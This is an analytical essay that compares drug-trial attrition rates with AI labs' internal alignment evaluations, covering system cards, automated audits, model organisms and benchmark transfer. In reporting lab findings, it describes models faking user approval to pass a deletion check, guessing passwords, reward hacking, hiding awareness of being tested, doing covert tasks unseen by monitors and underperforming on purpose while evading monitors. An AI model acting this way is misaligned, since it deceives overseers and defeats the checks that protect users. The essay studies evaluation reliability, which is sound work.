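# What drug trial attrition suggests about trusting AI labs' internal alignment evaluations

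## How drugs are tested and how AI labs test alignment

Before a company may sell a new drug, it has to test it on cells and animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, and usually then on thousands. Most drugs that enter human trials do not complete them. AI labs also test their models before release. Some of these tests concern alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee.

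Drug developers and AI labs both test a product under artificial conditions, usually with a lot of money at stake, and infer how it will behave in ordinary use. Medicine has decades of records on how often that inference was wrong. AI developers have a few years of experience and far fewer follow-ups, so it is tempting to use the drug record as a guide to what to expect. How much we can learn from it depends on how similar the two kinds of testing are.

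### The stages of drug testing

Drug testing in the United States starts with preclinical studies in the laboratory and on animals. These are usually small, but according to Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida, they must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. The researchers then decide for themselves whether the drug is worth trying in people. If they decide it is, they send an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers look at the plan before anyone takes a dose.

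The eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines three phases of human trials. Phase 1 is the first use in humans, generally on 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Investigators want to know how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. They may also see early signs that it works, but mainly they need to learn enough to design a sound Phase 2.

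In Phase 2 the drug goes to people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred of them. In these controlled studies, investigators compare the treated patients with others who get, say, a placebo or an existing treatment. Phase 3 starts only once there is preliminary evidence that the drug works. It usually involves several hundred to several thousand subjects and is meant to weigh overall benefit against risk and give doctors a basis for prescribing. MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives a wider range for Phase 3, 300 to 30,000 people, and puts the three phases at about 1.5, 2 and 3.5 years.

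Between phases, the company mostly decides whether to continue, and it can abandon a drug at any time. The FDA's power at this point is to stop trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.22 General principles of the IND submission* (2011), the agency reviews every phase to protect the safety and rights of the subjects, and in Phases 2 and 3 it also reviews the scientific quality of the work. Under a rule that the FDA defended against objections, it can put a Phase 2 or 3 study on hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives", even if the study would harm nobody. Otherwise, developers have a lot of freedom. They can ask the FDA for advice on the design of their Phase 3 trials, but they don't have to take it.

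At approval, the decision passes from the developer to government reviewers, who examine everything from the early laboratory work onwards and determine whether the developer has proved the drug safe and effective enough. MSD Manuals estimates that this review takes six months to a year. After approval, companies run Phase 4 studies on drugs already in use, and the FDA collects reports of suspected harm in a database of adverse events.

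### How a lab tests alignment

An alignment technique is a training method or other intervention meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. An internal alignment evaluation is a test of a model's behaviour or motives that the model's developer designs, runs and reports. No regulation divides this work into phases, and practice differs between companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good recent example of a company reporting its evaluations. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards against misuse. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that a system card is a technical report on how an AI system's makers developed, evaluated and deployed it.

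The closest equivalent to animal testing happens long before anyone writes such a card. Training a frontier model is expensive, so researchers often try a new technique on a smaller or older model first. They can also use a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a fault, such as a hidden goal, to see whether a technique removes the fault or a test detects it. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies serve a similar purpose. Anthropic included model organism exercises in its published evidence on misalignment risk for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

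Tests that use a weaker model in place of the one being trained can miss problems. Anthropic searches new training environments (simulated tasks in which the model earns reward for success) for loopholes before training on them. It searched some of its computer-use environments with older, less capable models, which missed certain tricks that Mythos 5.1 later found during training.

Once a candidate model exists, the company tests its behaviour directly. Anthropic tested saved versions throughout the later part of training, as well as the final model. The testers looked for lying, attempts to get out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and reward hacking, which is earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. Some of these tests are fixed sets of prompts, and others are interactive. The broadest is an automated audit in which one AI model plays the user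 and invents the results of the actions taken by the model being tested, while another scores that model's behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the audit takes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, runs 2,300 sessions on each model and scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, released in July, and better than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts for the assessment, and experts read hundreds of them.

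Testers also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, for signs of something that its text leaves out. In Mythos 5.1, they found cases where the activations represented that the model was in a test but its text didn't mention this, and others where the model made something up and internally represented it as false. The procedure was more systematic for the next version, 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading activations goes through each audit transcript, and a judge then scores each internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the state seems connected to a concrete choice the model made.

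The next stage is use inside the company, which is already a form of deployment. Anthropic ran an alignment assessment on Claude Mythos Preview before using the model for internal work. With 5.1, an automated monitor checked internal traffic and found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model passed the check by quoting words the user had never written.

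Finally, the company writes up what it found and decides whether to release the model. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. It ran most of the 5.1 evaluations in-house, and outside partners contributed some. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was released with an independent review of its conclusions by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but the reviewer has no power to delay a release. Monitoring continues after release, though a good part of it isn't aimed at misalignment. For instance, the screening of customers' cybersecurity requests that Anthropic describes in the 5.1 card looks for people misusing the model, not for the model misbehaving on its own.

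### The two processes side by side

| Drug stage and usual number of subjects | What investigators want to know | Who decides whether to go on | Nearest step in alignment testing | Established counterpart in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical: cells and animals | Is the drug safe enough to try in people, and at what dose? | The developer, then the FDA on the IND | Trying a technique on small, older or deliberately flawed models | Yes, though practice varies |
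| Phase 1: 20 to 80 people | How does the body handle it, and what are the side effects? | The developer; the FDA can impose a hold | Testing snapshots during training | Partly |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients | Does it work, compared with a control? | The developer; the FDA can impose a hold | Behavioural tests, audits and inspection of internals, mostly without a control | Partly |
| Phase 3: several hundred to several thousand | Does the benefit outweigh the risk? | The developer; the FDA can impose a hold | Pilot use by the company's own staff | **None** |
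| Regulatory review | Has the developer proved safety and effectiveness? | The FDA | The company's own system card and risk report | **None** |
| Monitoring after approval: everyone who takes the drug | What harms did the trials miss? | The FDA and the developer | Company monitoring of traffic | Partly; no standard public system for reporting harms |

Medicine has also built institutions around these stages that do not belong to the developer. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, lists the ethics committees that review trials, the safety boards, the public trial registries, and the adverse event database, and marks the AI entry for each "Not a standard". AI developers do face some regulation. Anthropic, for example, keeps a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice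 under the EU's AI Act, which documents how it assesses and reduces serious risks. Neither regime requires a developer to prove to an agency, before release, that its alignment techniques work.

Many drugs disappoint in Phase 3, before the public can buy them. Alignment testing has no equivalent stage, so labs will tend to discover similar disappointments once people are already using their models.

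Drugs also change more slowly than AI models. A drug spends about seven years in human trials, by MSD Manuals' figures, and the molecule stays the same throughout. If the developer changes it, new studies have to show that the old evidence still applies, according to the physician's essay. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, ten weeks after the release of 5.1. A technique that a lab tested on one model is soon used on another, so the evidence for it has to carry over to the new model.

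It is hard, though, to decide what corresponds to the drug in this comparison. A clinical trial isolates a treatment's effect by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. A system card is mostly about a model, which corresponds to the patient. That model has had dozens of interventions at once, and there is usually no otherwise identical model without them to compare it with. Good evaluation results are therefore encouraging about the model but are very weak evidence that any particular intervention worked.

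### Technique, model and risk

It therefore helps to distinguish three similar-sounding claims: that a technique works, that a particular model is aligned, and that the overall risk is low.

"The technique works" is a causal claim. It means that a model trained with the technique behaves better than it would have without it, so the natural evidence is a comparison. The 5.1 card describes training changes that could lead to such a claim. Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use environments had been rewarding the model for guessing passwords. In a follow-up test that presented a login screen but no credentials, every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in 100% of runs. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or left obvious room for it. Anthropic removed these from future training runs until it could improve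 them, and added new environments that discourage cheating. Only tests of later models can show whether those changes work.

"This model is aligned" is a claim about one finished model, regardless of how it was made. In practice, companies make a comparative claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, presents that model as the most aligned to date on the company's own audit. A model can fit that description even if one of the techniques used to make it had no effect, and a technique can also help a great deal while leaving the model far from aligned.

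"The overall risk is low" is a claim about the world, and it depends on how the model behaves, what it can do, what it has access to and who is watching. Claude Mythos Preview shows how much such a claim can differ from one about the model alone. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rarer occasions when it misbehaves. In the accompanying risk update, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

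A risk rating can also hold steady while some of the evidence about a model gets worse. On LinuxArena, a test that includes carrying out a covert task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic still kept its risk rating at "low", in part because it had since switched to a stronger monitoring model. It also acknowledged that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, since staff had used the newer model less, but judged that this hardly mattered because other arguments supported the same conclusion. Anthropic deliberately relies on several arguments, and its February *Risk Report* (2026) likewise treats the alignment assessment as one claim among several, alongside expectations based on earlier models. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk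 was still low for the newest model, but wrote that Anthropic's marginal calls on its risk categories come down to "vibes".

The drug record bears most directly on the claim about techniques. For that claim, the event to count is a deployment failure, in which a technique's reported benefit proves absent or much smaller in real use, including use inside the lab. For example, it would be a deployment failure if Anthropic's repaired training cut password-guessing from 100% of test runs to 5%, but the resulting model still guessed nine times out of ten when it met a login screen on a real computer. The invented quotation in the deletion case is not by itself a deployment failure, because the techniques behind that model may have made such incidents a hundred times rarer. A technique that researchers drop after poor results in the lab does not count either, since nobody relied on it. Anyone who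 wants to count failures has to choose a threshold for "much smaller" beforehand.

Suppose an AI lab reports, based on its own tests, that an alignment technique works. How likely is the benefit to last in deployment? Medical researchers can estimate the equivalent probability for drugs, and they have a fair idea of why promising results so often fade. The open questions are whether the same causes affect AI labs' alignment tests, whether they are stronger or weaker there, and whether the remedies adopted in medicine would help.

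## How often promising drugs fail, and for what reasons

Roughly one in fifteen of the drugs that companies start testing on people reaches the market. This figure comes from Citeline, which sells data on drug development, and covers 2014 to 2023. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) calculated it from 10,954 development programmes. A programme is one drug tested against one disease, so a drug tested against four diseases counts four times.

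Chancellor gives a transition rate for each phase, which is the share of programmes that advance to the next phase. Multiplying the rates from any phase onward gives the chance of approval from that phase.

| Stage | Transition rate | Programmes left, out of 1,000 that enter Phase I | Chance of approval on entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 | 14% |
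| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 | 50% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 | 92% |

Phase II is the hardest stage to pass. It is usually the first time patients on the drug are compared with patients who aren't taking it, and 72% of the programmes that enter it end there. A drug that has passed Phase II has a 0.55 × 0.918 = 50% chance of approval. That is probably the most instructive number in the table for anyone thinking about AI labs, because these drugs had done well enough in patients for their developers to pay for much larger trials, and half of them still never reached the market.

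Attrition, the share of candidates entering a stage that never reach approval, is 93% from the start of Phase I, 86% from Phase II and 50% from Phase III. People who say that 90% of drugs fail are counting from the first human dose. The rate is higher when counted from the laboratory. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, a 2019 modelling study, estimates that about 96% of preclinical programmes fail.

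Drugs entering Phase I have also become less likely to win approval. Earlier analyses of the same database put the chance at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The transition rate fell most in Phase I, from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. According to Chancellor, this is because companies used to treat Phase I as a safety check on healthy volunteers, but now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a shorter account from Citeline's parent company, Norstella, notes that Phase I is still largely about safety and that the new practice therefore can't explain the whole drop.

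Transition rates for Phases II and III also fell, though by less. If companies had only shifted their failures to Phase I, the drugs that survived it should have done better afterwards, so something else must have changed. Chancellor suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs, that new drugs have to improve on better existing treatments, and that firms are taking bigger risks on conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. More recently, though, the IQVIA Institute, a research group within a large health data company, attributed better productivity in 2024 to a rise in Phase III success. Its research director Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, described industry-wide success rates in 2025 as steady.

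### Why the estimates disagree

Other researchers have estimated success rates two or three times as high as Citeline's. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, calculated rates of both 6.9% and 13.8% from the same records on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. The rates differ only because the researchers handled missing trials in two different ways.

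Suppose a database lists 100 drugs in Phase II, and 30 of them later appear in Phase III. Another 40 drugs appear in Phase III with no Phase II trial on record. The usual method, which Wong and colleagues call "phase-by-phase", leaves out those 40 and gives a transition rate of 30/100, or 30%. In their own "path-by-path" method, they assume that the 40 passed a Phase II trial that is missing from the database. They add the 40 to both the successes and the total, which gives 70/140, or 50%.

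The path-by-path method is better when the records are nearly complete, because leaving out successful drugs biases the overall rate downwards. But it can only fill gaps for drugs that went on to a later phase. If a drug failed in an unrecorded Phase II trial, there is no Phase III record to show that the trial is missing. The method also counts drugs that skipped Phase II as having passed it. Wong and colleagues' results differ most from earlier work in the Phase II success rate, which they put at 58.3%, compared with 30.7% and 32.4% in two earlier studies. They think their treatment of missing trials may be the reason.

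Researchers also disagree about what to count. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted active ingredients instead of programmes. If a company tests a drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, the success rate is 20% by programme and 100% by ingredient. Across 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022, they counted 2,092 ingredients and 274 new drug approvals. They report an average success rate of 14.3%, with every company weighted equally. Pooling all the ingredients gives 274/2,092, or 13.1%.

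The study's method also has a timing problem, which the paper acknowledges. Some drugs approved early in the period had entered trials before 2006, and some that entered late hadn't had time to finish by 2022. The study also covers only large, experienced companies. Smaller biotech firms, which dominate some of the other datasets, may have fewer resources and be more willing to take risks.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Approved, from Phase I |
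|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | Drug–disease programmes, phase-by-phase | 2014–2023 | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | Drug–disease programmes, phase-by-phase | 2000–2015 | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues | Drug–disease programmes, path-by-path | 2000–2015 | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | Each drug's lead disease only, path-by-path | 2000–2015 | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | Ingredients with a first approval, 18 large firms | 2006–2022 | 14.3% |

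Some published "success rates" are for individual trials, but a drug usually needs several successful trials. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026), for example, reports the share of trials that met their main goal, which was 36% for 2025, up from 33% the year before.

Anyone compiling a similar record for alignment techniques would have to make the same choices. If a lab reports that a technique reduces both lying and reward hacking, but in deployment it reduces only lying, they would have to decide whether to count that as one success out of one or one out of two. With drugs, such choices change the estimated success rate from about 7% to over 20%.

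### Differences between diseases

Approval rates also vary widely by disease. In Chancellor's data, the chance of approval from Phase I runs from 19.1% for blood disorders down to 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Wong and colleagues found an even wider range by the path-by-path method, from 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases to 3.4% for cancer drugs. The rates change over time too. Wong and colleagues' year-by-year figure for cancer was 1.7% in 2012 and 8.3% in 2015.

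Part of the spread reflects how well researchers understand a disease and whether they can reliably measure improvement. Choosing the right patients seems to help too. Wong and colleagues found an overall success rate of 10.3% for trials that used a biological marker, such as a mutation, to select patients, and 5.5% for trials that didn't. But some of the spread reflects commercial decisions. So many companies develop similar cancer drugs that only the most distinctive have much prospect of selling, according to Chancellor, and poor market prospects are a leading reason for dropping a drug. The low success rate for cancer drugs is therefore only partly a sign that early cancer trials are misleading.

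### The reasons companies give

The longest record of failures comes from *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026). NAMs are "new approach methodologies", ways of testing drugs without animals. The researchers searched the medical literature from 1963 onwards and found 60 estimates of attrition from Phase I to approval in 32 usable publications. Average attrition was 89.7% in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s.

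Several of the publications also recorded why drugs failed. Filipova and colleagues sorted the reasons into biological ones (the drug didn't work well enough, harmed people or behaved badly in the body) and all others. Biological reasons accounted for 77% of failures on average, and for more than half in each of the 36 datasets.

The 77% is fairly rough because it is a plain average of datasets that cover from 8 to 503 failed drugs, and some of the datasets probably overlap. The biological share may be too low, because "non-biological" includes cases where the company gave no reason, and a company may prefer to say it dropped a disappointing drug because of a change of strategy. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign against animal testing or for firms that sell alternatives, though they registered their protocol in advance and had two reviewers extract the data independently.

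Among drugs that failed late in development, Hwang and colleagues (2016) attributed 57% of failures to lack of efficacy, 17% to safety and 22% to commercial reasons, as cited in *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Another recent paper, *From vivarium to NAM-centred laboratory*, attributes 40–50% of failures across drug development to lack of efficacy, about 30% to toxicity, 10–15% to poor drug-like properties and about 10% to commercial or strategic reasons. Lack of efficacy is the largest cause in both breakdowns, but the other figures differ a good deal.

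A third analysis seems to contradict both, but it counted only trials that stopped early. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells software to drug developers, announced that strategic business decisions were the leading reason for Phase III terminations between 2013 and 2023. A drug that completes its Phase III trial and turns out not to work isn't in that count, so business reasons make up a larger share than they would among all failures.

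The breakdown of late-stage failures by Hwang and colleagues helps estimate why half of the drugs that pass Phase II never reach approval. If their percentages apply to Citeline's programmes, about 28% of the drugs entering Phase III fail because they don't work well enough, 8% because they aren't safe enough and 11% for commercial reasons. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets from different periods, but it suggests that the 50% figure considerably overstates how often a good Phase II result is wrong about efficacy.

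### Drugs that AI helped to discover

In the last few years, companies have started trials of drugs that AI helped to find or design. In their review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) put the success rate of these drugs at 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II, based on roughly sixty molecules. The Phase I rate is far above the industry's. The Phase II rate is within the historical range, but it could still change a good deal because fewer of the molecules have reached that phase.

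Roland made a fairer comparison, between AI-enabled programmes at small companies and other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, a substantially higher rate than the others. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few have finished Phase III to analyse. Roland warns that the group is small, but sees the Phase II result as good news. If AI had merely hurried weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II.

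In most of the programmes Roland looked at, AI had designed a molecule, usually to act on a biological target that researchers already knew about. This could explain why AI would help in Phase I but not in Phase II. AI can design a molecule that the body absorbs well and tolerates, which is mostly what Phase I tests. Phase II tests whether acting on the target affects the disease, and a better molecule can't help if the target is wrong.

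An AI lab could see the same pattern if it got better at producing techniques that pass its early tests. A higher pass rate might reflect a real improvement in what those tests measure, but the lab would learn little from it about properties that only matter later.

### Do high failure rates show that the early tests are bad?

Filipova and colleagues attribute drug failures in human trials at least partly to inadequate preclinical tests. Before a drug enters human trials, it has usually shown good safety and efficacy results in animals. They argue that if most drugs that fail in humans do so because they are unsafe or ineffective, the current preclinical tests don't predict human results well enough.

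Groenen objected in a letter to the journal, and Filipova and colleagues published a reply in September 2026. According to the reply, Groenen argued that attrition has stayed high because of an "economic equilibrium" in which companies abandon drugs early on purpose, regulators ask for more than they used to, and the remaining diseases are harder to treat. On this view, the failure rate largely reflects how much risk the industry has chosen to take.

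Groenen also argued that the synthesis confuses where a drug fails with why it fails. A drug may fall short on a biological measure because somebody chose the wrong target or misunderstood the disease. The important question is therefore how well the whole chain of decisions predicts success, and replacing animal tests would leave much of that chain unchanged. One piece of evidence in the exchange comes from AstraZeneca, which overhauled how it chose and tested drugs and reported that its success rate rose from 4% to 19%.

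Filipova and colleagues replied that they had neither measured how well animal tests predict human results nor called those tests the root cause. They accept that economics may affect which drugs companies develop and when they stop, but they don't think it explains why biological reasons outnumber the others in all 36 datasets. AstraZeneca changed many things at once, including its use of human-based tests, so no one can tell from its improvement which change mattered.

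The reply is right that Groenen's sources don't establish how much of attrition is economic. Its point about the 36 datasets is weaker, because the recorded reason for a failure explains why that drug failed but not why the company was testing so many drugs that were unlikely to work. Suppose a company knowingly develops ten drugs that each have a one in ten chance of working. About nine will fail, and the company will record "lack of efficacy" for each. All of its failures would then be attributed to biology, even though the company chose to take the risk.

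Better tests might not reduce attrition. Kola and Landis (2004), whom both sides cite, reported that attrition due to how the body absorbs and processes drugs fell from about 40% in 1991 to below 10% in 2000, but overall attrition did not fall. Groenen takes this to mean that the failures moved elsewhere, while Filipova and colleagues point out that Kola and Landis raised this only as a possibility.

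Companies choose their risks, but that doesn't make the early tests good. The company in the example bets on ten drugs because it can't know beforehand which one will work. With a perfect early test, it would develop only that one. *The 5% Problem*, a review from July 2026, accepts that drugs can miss approval for reasons unrelated to animal tests, such as lack of funding. It also notes that when a drug proves ineffective or toxic in people, an animal test had usually suggested otherwise. Both explanations can therefore be right, and the attrition rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

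### Why attrition is not a false-positive rate

A test's false-positive rate is the share of ineffective drugs that it passes. This rate cannot be calculated from attrition figures alone, because two companies with equally good tests can have very different attrition.

Say that both run Phase II trials that pass 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. The first company develops close relatives of existing drugs, and half of its candidates work. The second goes after Alzheimer's disease, and one in ten of its candidates works. Out of 100 candidates, the first company sends 40 working drugs and 5 useless ones to Phase III. The second sends 8 working drugs and 9 useless ones. If Phase III catches every useless drug and passes the rest, attrition from Phase III will be 11% at the first company and 53% at the second. The false-positive rate is 10% at both. (The positive predictive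 value, the probability that a drug which passed really works, is 89% at one and 47% at the other.)

The second company could lower its attrition by demanding stronger results in Phase II. If the stricter bar passed 2% of useless drugs and 50% of working ones, only about 26% of the drugs entering Phase III would fail there, but the company would have rejected half of the drugs that work. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* notes more generally that every decision to invest selects what enters the next phase, so success in later trials depends on earlier choices.

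Companies have good reason to tolerate many failures, because one big success can pay for the rest. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that perhaps 2 in 100 biological targets lead to a licensed drug. At those odds, a company would need about 114 independent programmes for a 90% chance of at least one success, since the chance of all 114 failing is 0.98^114, or about 10%. AbbVie had the lowest success rate of the 18 companies Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%, but its anti-inflammatory drug Humira had sales of nearly $200 billion.

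Attrition rates also leave out the drugs that a test wrongly rejected. Once a company drops a drug after a bad animal study, it usually never finds out whether the drug would have worked in people. Nobody can therefore calculate how well a test separates good candidates from bad ones from the drugs that passed alone.

For these reasons, neither the 93% nor the 50% carries over to AI labs, and even the 28% depends on which drugs companies chose to put into Phase III. A lab that makes small adjustments to training methods it already trusts should see fewer failures than one trying something new on a much more capable model, even if both use the same tests. A drug company also loses a great deal of money on a failed Phase III trial, so it has a strong reason to drop weak candidates beforehand. An AI lab loses little by leaving a useless technique in its training process, and without a Phase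 III it may never notice that the technique doesn't work. Estimating how often a lab's techniques fail would require knowing what share of the candidates work and how often the lab's tests pass one that doesn't. System cards, which mostly describe finished models, aren't designed to provide either number.

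## When test conditions differ from real use

A test can pass a useless candidate because its conditions differ too much from real use. In drug development, the largest such difference is between animals and people.

A 2024 review by Ineichen and colleagues, cited by Filipova and colleagues, found that about half of the treatments tested in animals reached a human study and about 5% won approval. This agrees with the estimate that 96% of preclinical programmes fail. But like other attrition figures, the 5% is a poor measure of how well animal tests work.

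Side effects allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can check whether a harm that appeared in people had also appeared in animals. The IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies, did this and reported four figures:

- Sensitivity was 48%. Animals had shown about half of the harms that later occurred in people.
- Specificity was 84%. When people came to no harm, the animals usually hadn't either.
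- Positive predictive value was 43%. When animals showed a harm, people went on to show it a bit less than half the time.
- Negative predictive value was 86%. When animals showed no harm, people usually came to none.

These figures fit together if people came to harm in about a fifth of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, that would give roughly these numbers:

| | Harm in people | No harm in people | Total |
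|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 86% is high mainly because harm was uncommon, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Overall, 80% of the cases were harmless, and a clean animal study only lowered the chance of harm from 20% to about 13%. Similarly, if most models don't have a certain fault, most of those that pass an alignment test for it will be free of it, even if the test is poor.

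Other studies of side effects found that agreement between animal and human results ranged from good to very poor. In one study that Filipova and colleagues cite, only 19% of the serious side effects that emerged after drugs went on sale had shown up in animals. The figure is low partly because companies would have dropped many of the drugs that seriously harmed animals. A review of published agreement rates found that they ranged from 0% to 100% and had not improved over time, and that no factor reliably predicted agreement.

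### Predictive validity

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) define predictive validity as how closely a test's ranking of candidates would match their ranking on the outcome that matters, if the samples were large enough to remove chance. They measure it as a correlation across candidates, where 1 is a perfect test and 0 a useless one. They distinguish it from reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same answer when repeated. Testing a drug on more mice makes the result more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the differences between mice and people that limit the test's predictive validity.

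In their model, every candidate has a test score and a true quality. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is ρ. Suppose a company tests many candidates and develops the one with the highest score. On average, that candidate's true quality will be ρ times its score, both measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates tested | Expected top score | Expected quality if ρ = 0.5 | Expected quality if ρ = 0.6 |
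|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing 10,000 candidates at 0.5. With 10,000 candidates, the same improvement helps more than testing ten times as many. Extreme scores are rare, so the top score rises slowly as candidates are added, whereas average quality rises in proportion to the correlation. Scannell and Bosley measured positive predictive value instead of average quality, and found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates.

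*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a later paper by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives a historical example. Around the 1930s, researchers looked for antibacterial drugs by giving a few hundred compounds to infected animals. Around 2000, companies screened some ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets, with less success.

The effect is strongest when fewer than about one candidate in ten is any good. Good candidates are that rare among random chemicals, but may not be among alignment techniques, which researchers usually have some reason to expect to work. Predictive validity is also very hard to measure, because candidates that fail an early test never reach the later one. Even with complete data, distinguishing confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates. No lab has tested hundreds of alignment techniques both before and after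 deployment.

Scannell and Bosley also describe how an early test may agree well with the next test but poorly with the final outcome, so the early decisions look successful for a while. An AI lab could be misled in the same way if it tried a technique on a small model in invented scenarios and then on a large model in similar scenarios. The second result would look like independent confirmation, but the technique might only work in invented scenarios.

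Medicine's most relevant attempt to fix this problem is AstraZeneca's overhaul, after which its success rate rose from 4% to 19%. The company changed how it confirmed biological targets, modelled the movement of drugs through the body, used biomarkers, selected patients and assessed safety. It also began testing drugs on human-based systems such as organoids, small lab-grown tissues that mimic an organ. Because it made these changes together, other companies can't tell which ones to copy. AI labs can avoid this difficulty by giving a model the same task many times and changing one condition at a time.

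### From one model to the next

Animals that are more like humans tend to be better at predicting side effects in humans. Olson and colleagues (2000), also cited by Filipova and colleagues, found 63% agreement with human side effects for non-rodents and 43% for rodents. AI researchers who try a technique on a small or old model are similarly relying on its resemblance to larger or newer models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the effect of one intervention on several models, which system cards seldom do. OpenAI tested four models in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management, using ambiguous instructions that could easily lead to mistakes. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

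| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

Judging by its effect on the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy should have cut Astra's rate by more than half, but it cut the rate by about an eighth. This is partly good news, since OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful, which left less for the policy to correct. Still, most of the policy's own benefit disappeared within one model generation.

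It is more worrying when a method stops working because the new model is more capable. OpenAI checks for misbehaviour partly by having another model read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra leaves less evidence of misbehaviour there than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it can complete much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it seemed able to evade monitors designed to catch that. OpenAI is still investigating why. A lab that had validated its monitoring on Sol would have overestimated how much misbehaviour it would catch in Astra.

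### From chat to agents

Most safety benchmarks score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, with no other software around the model. In real use, the model often runs inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools and feeds the model's output back to it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether benchmark scores change when a scaffold is added.

The study tested six models available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on items from four benchmarks. These covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. Map-reduce splits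 a question into parts, handles them in separate calls to the model, and combines the results. Gringras preregistered the main study, making the hypotheses and planned analysis public before the data came in, and scored 60,112 responses.

| Setup | Responses scored as safe |
|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

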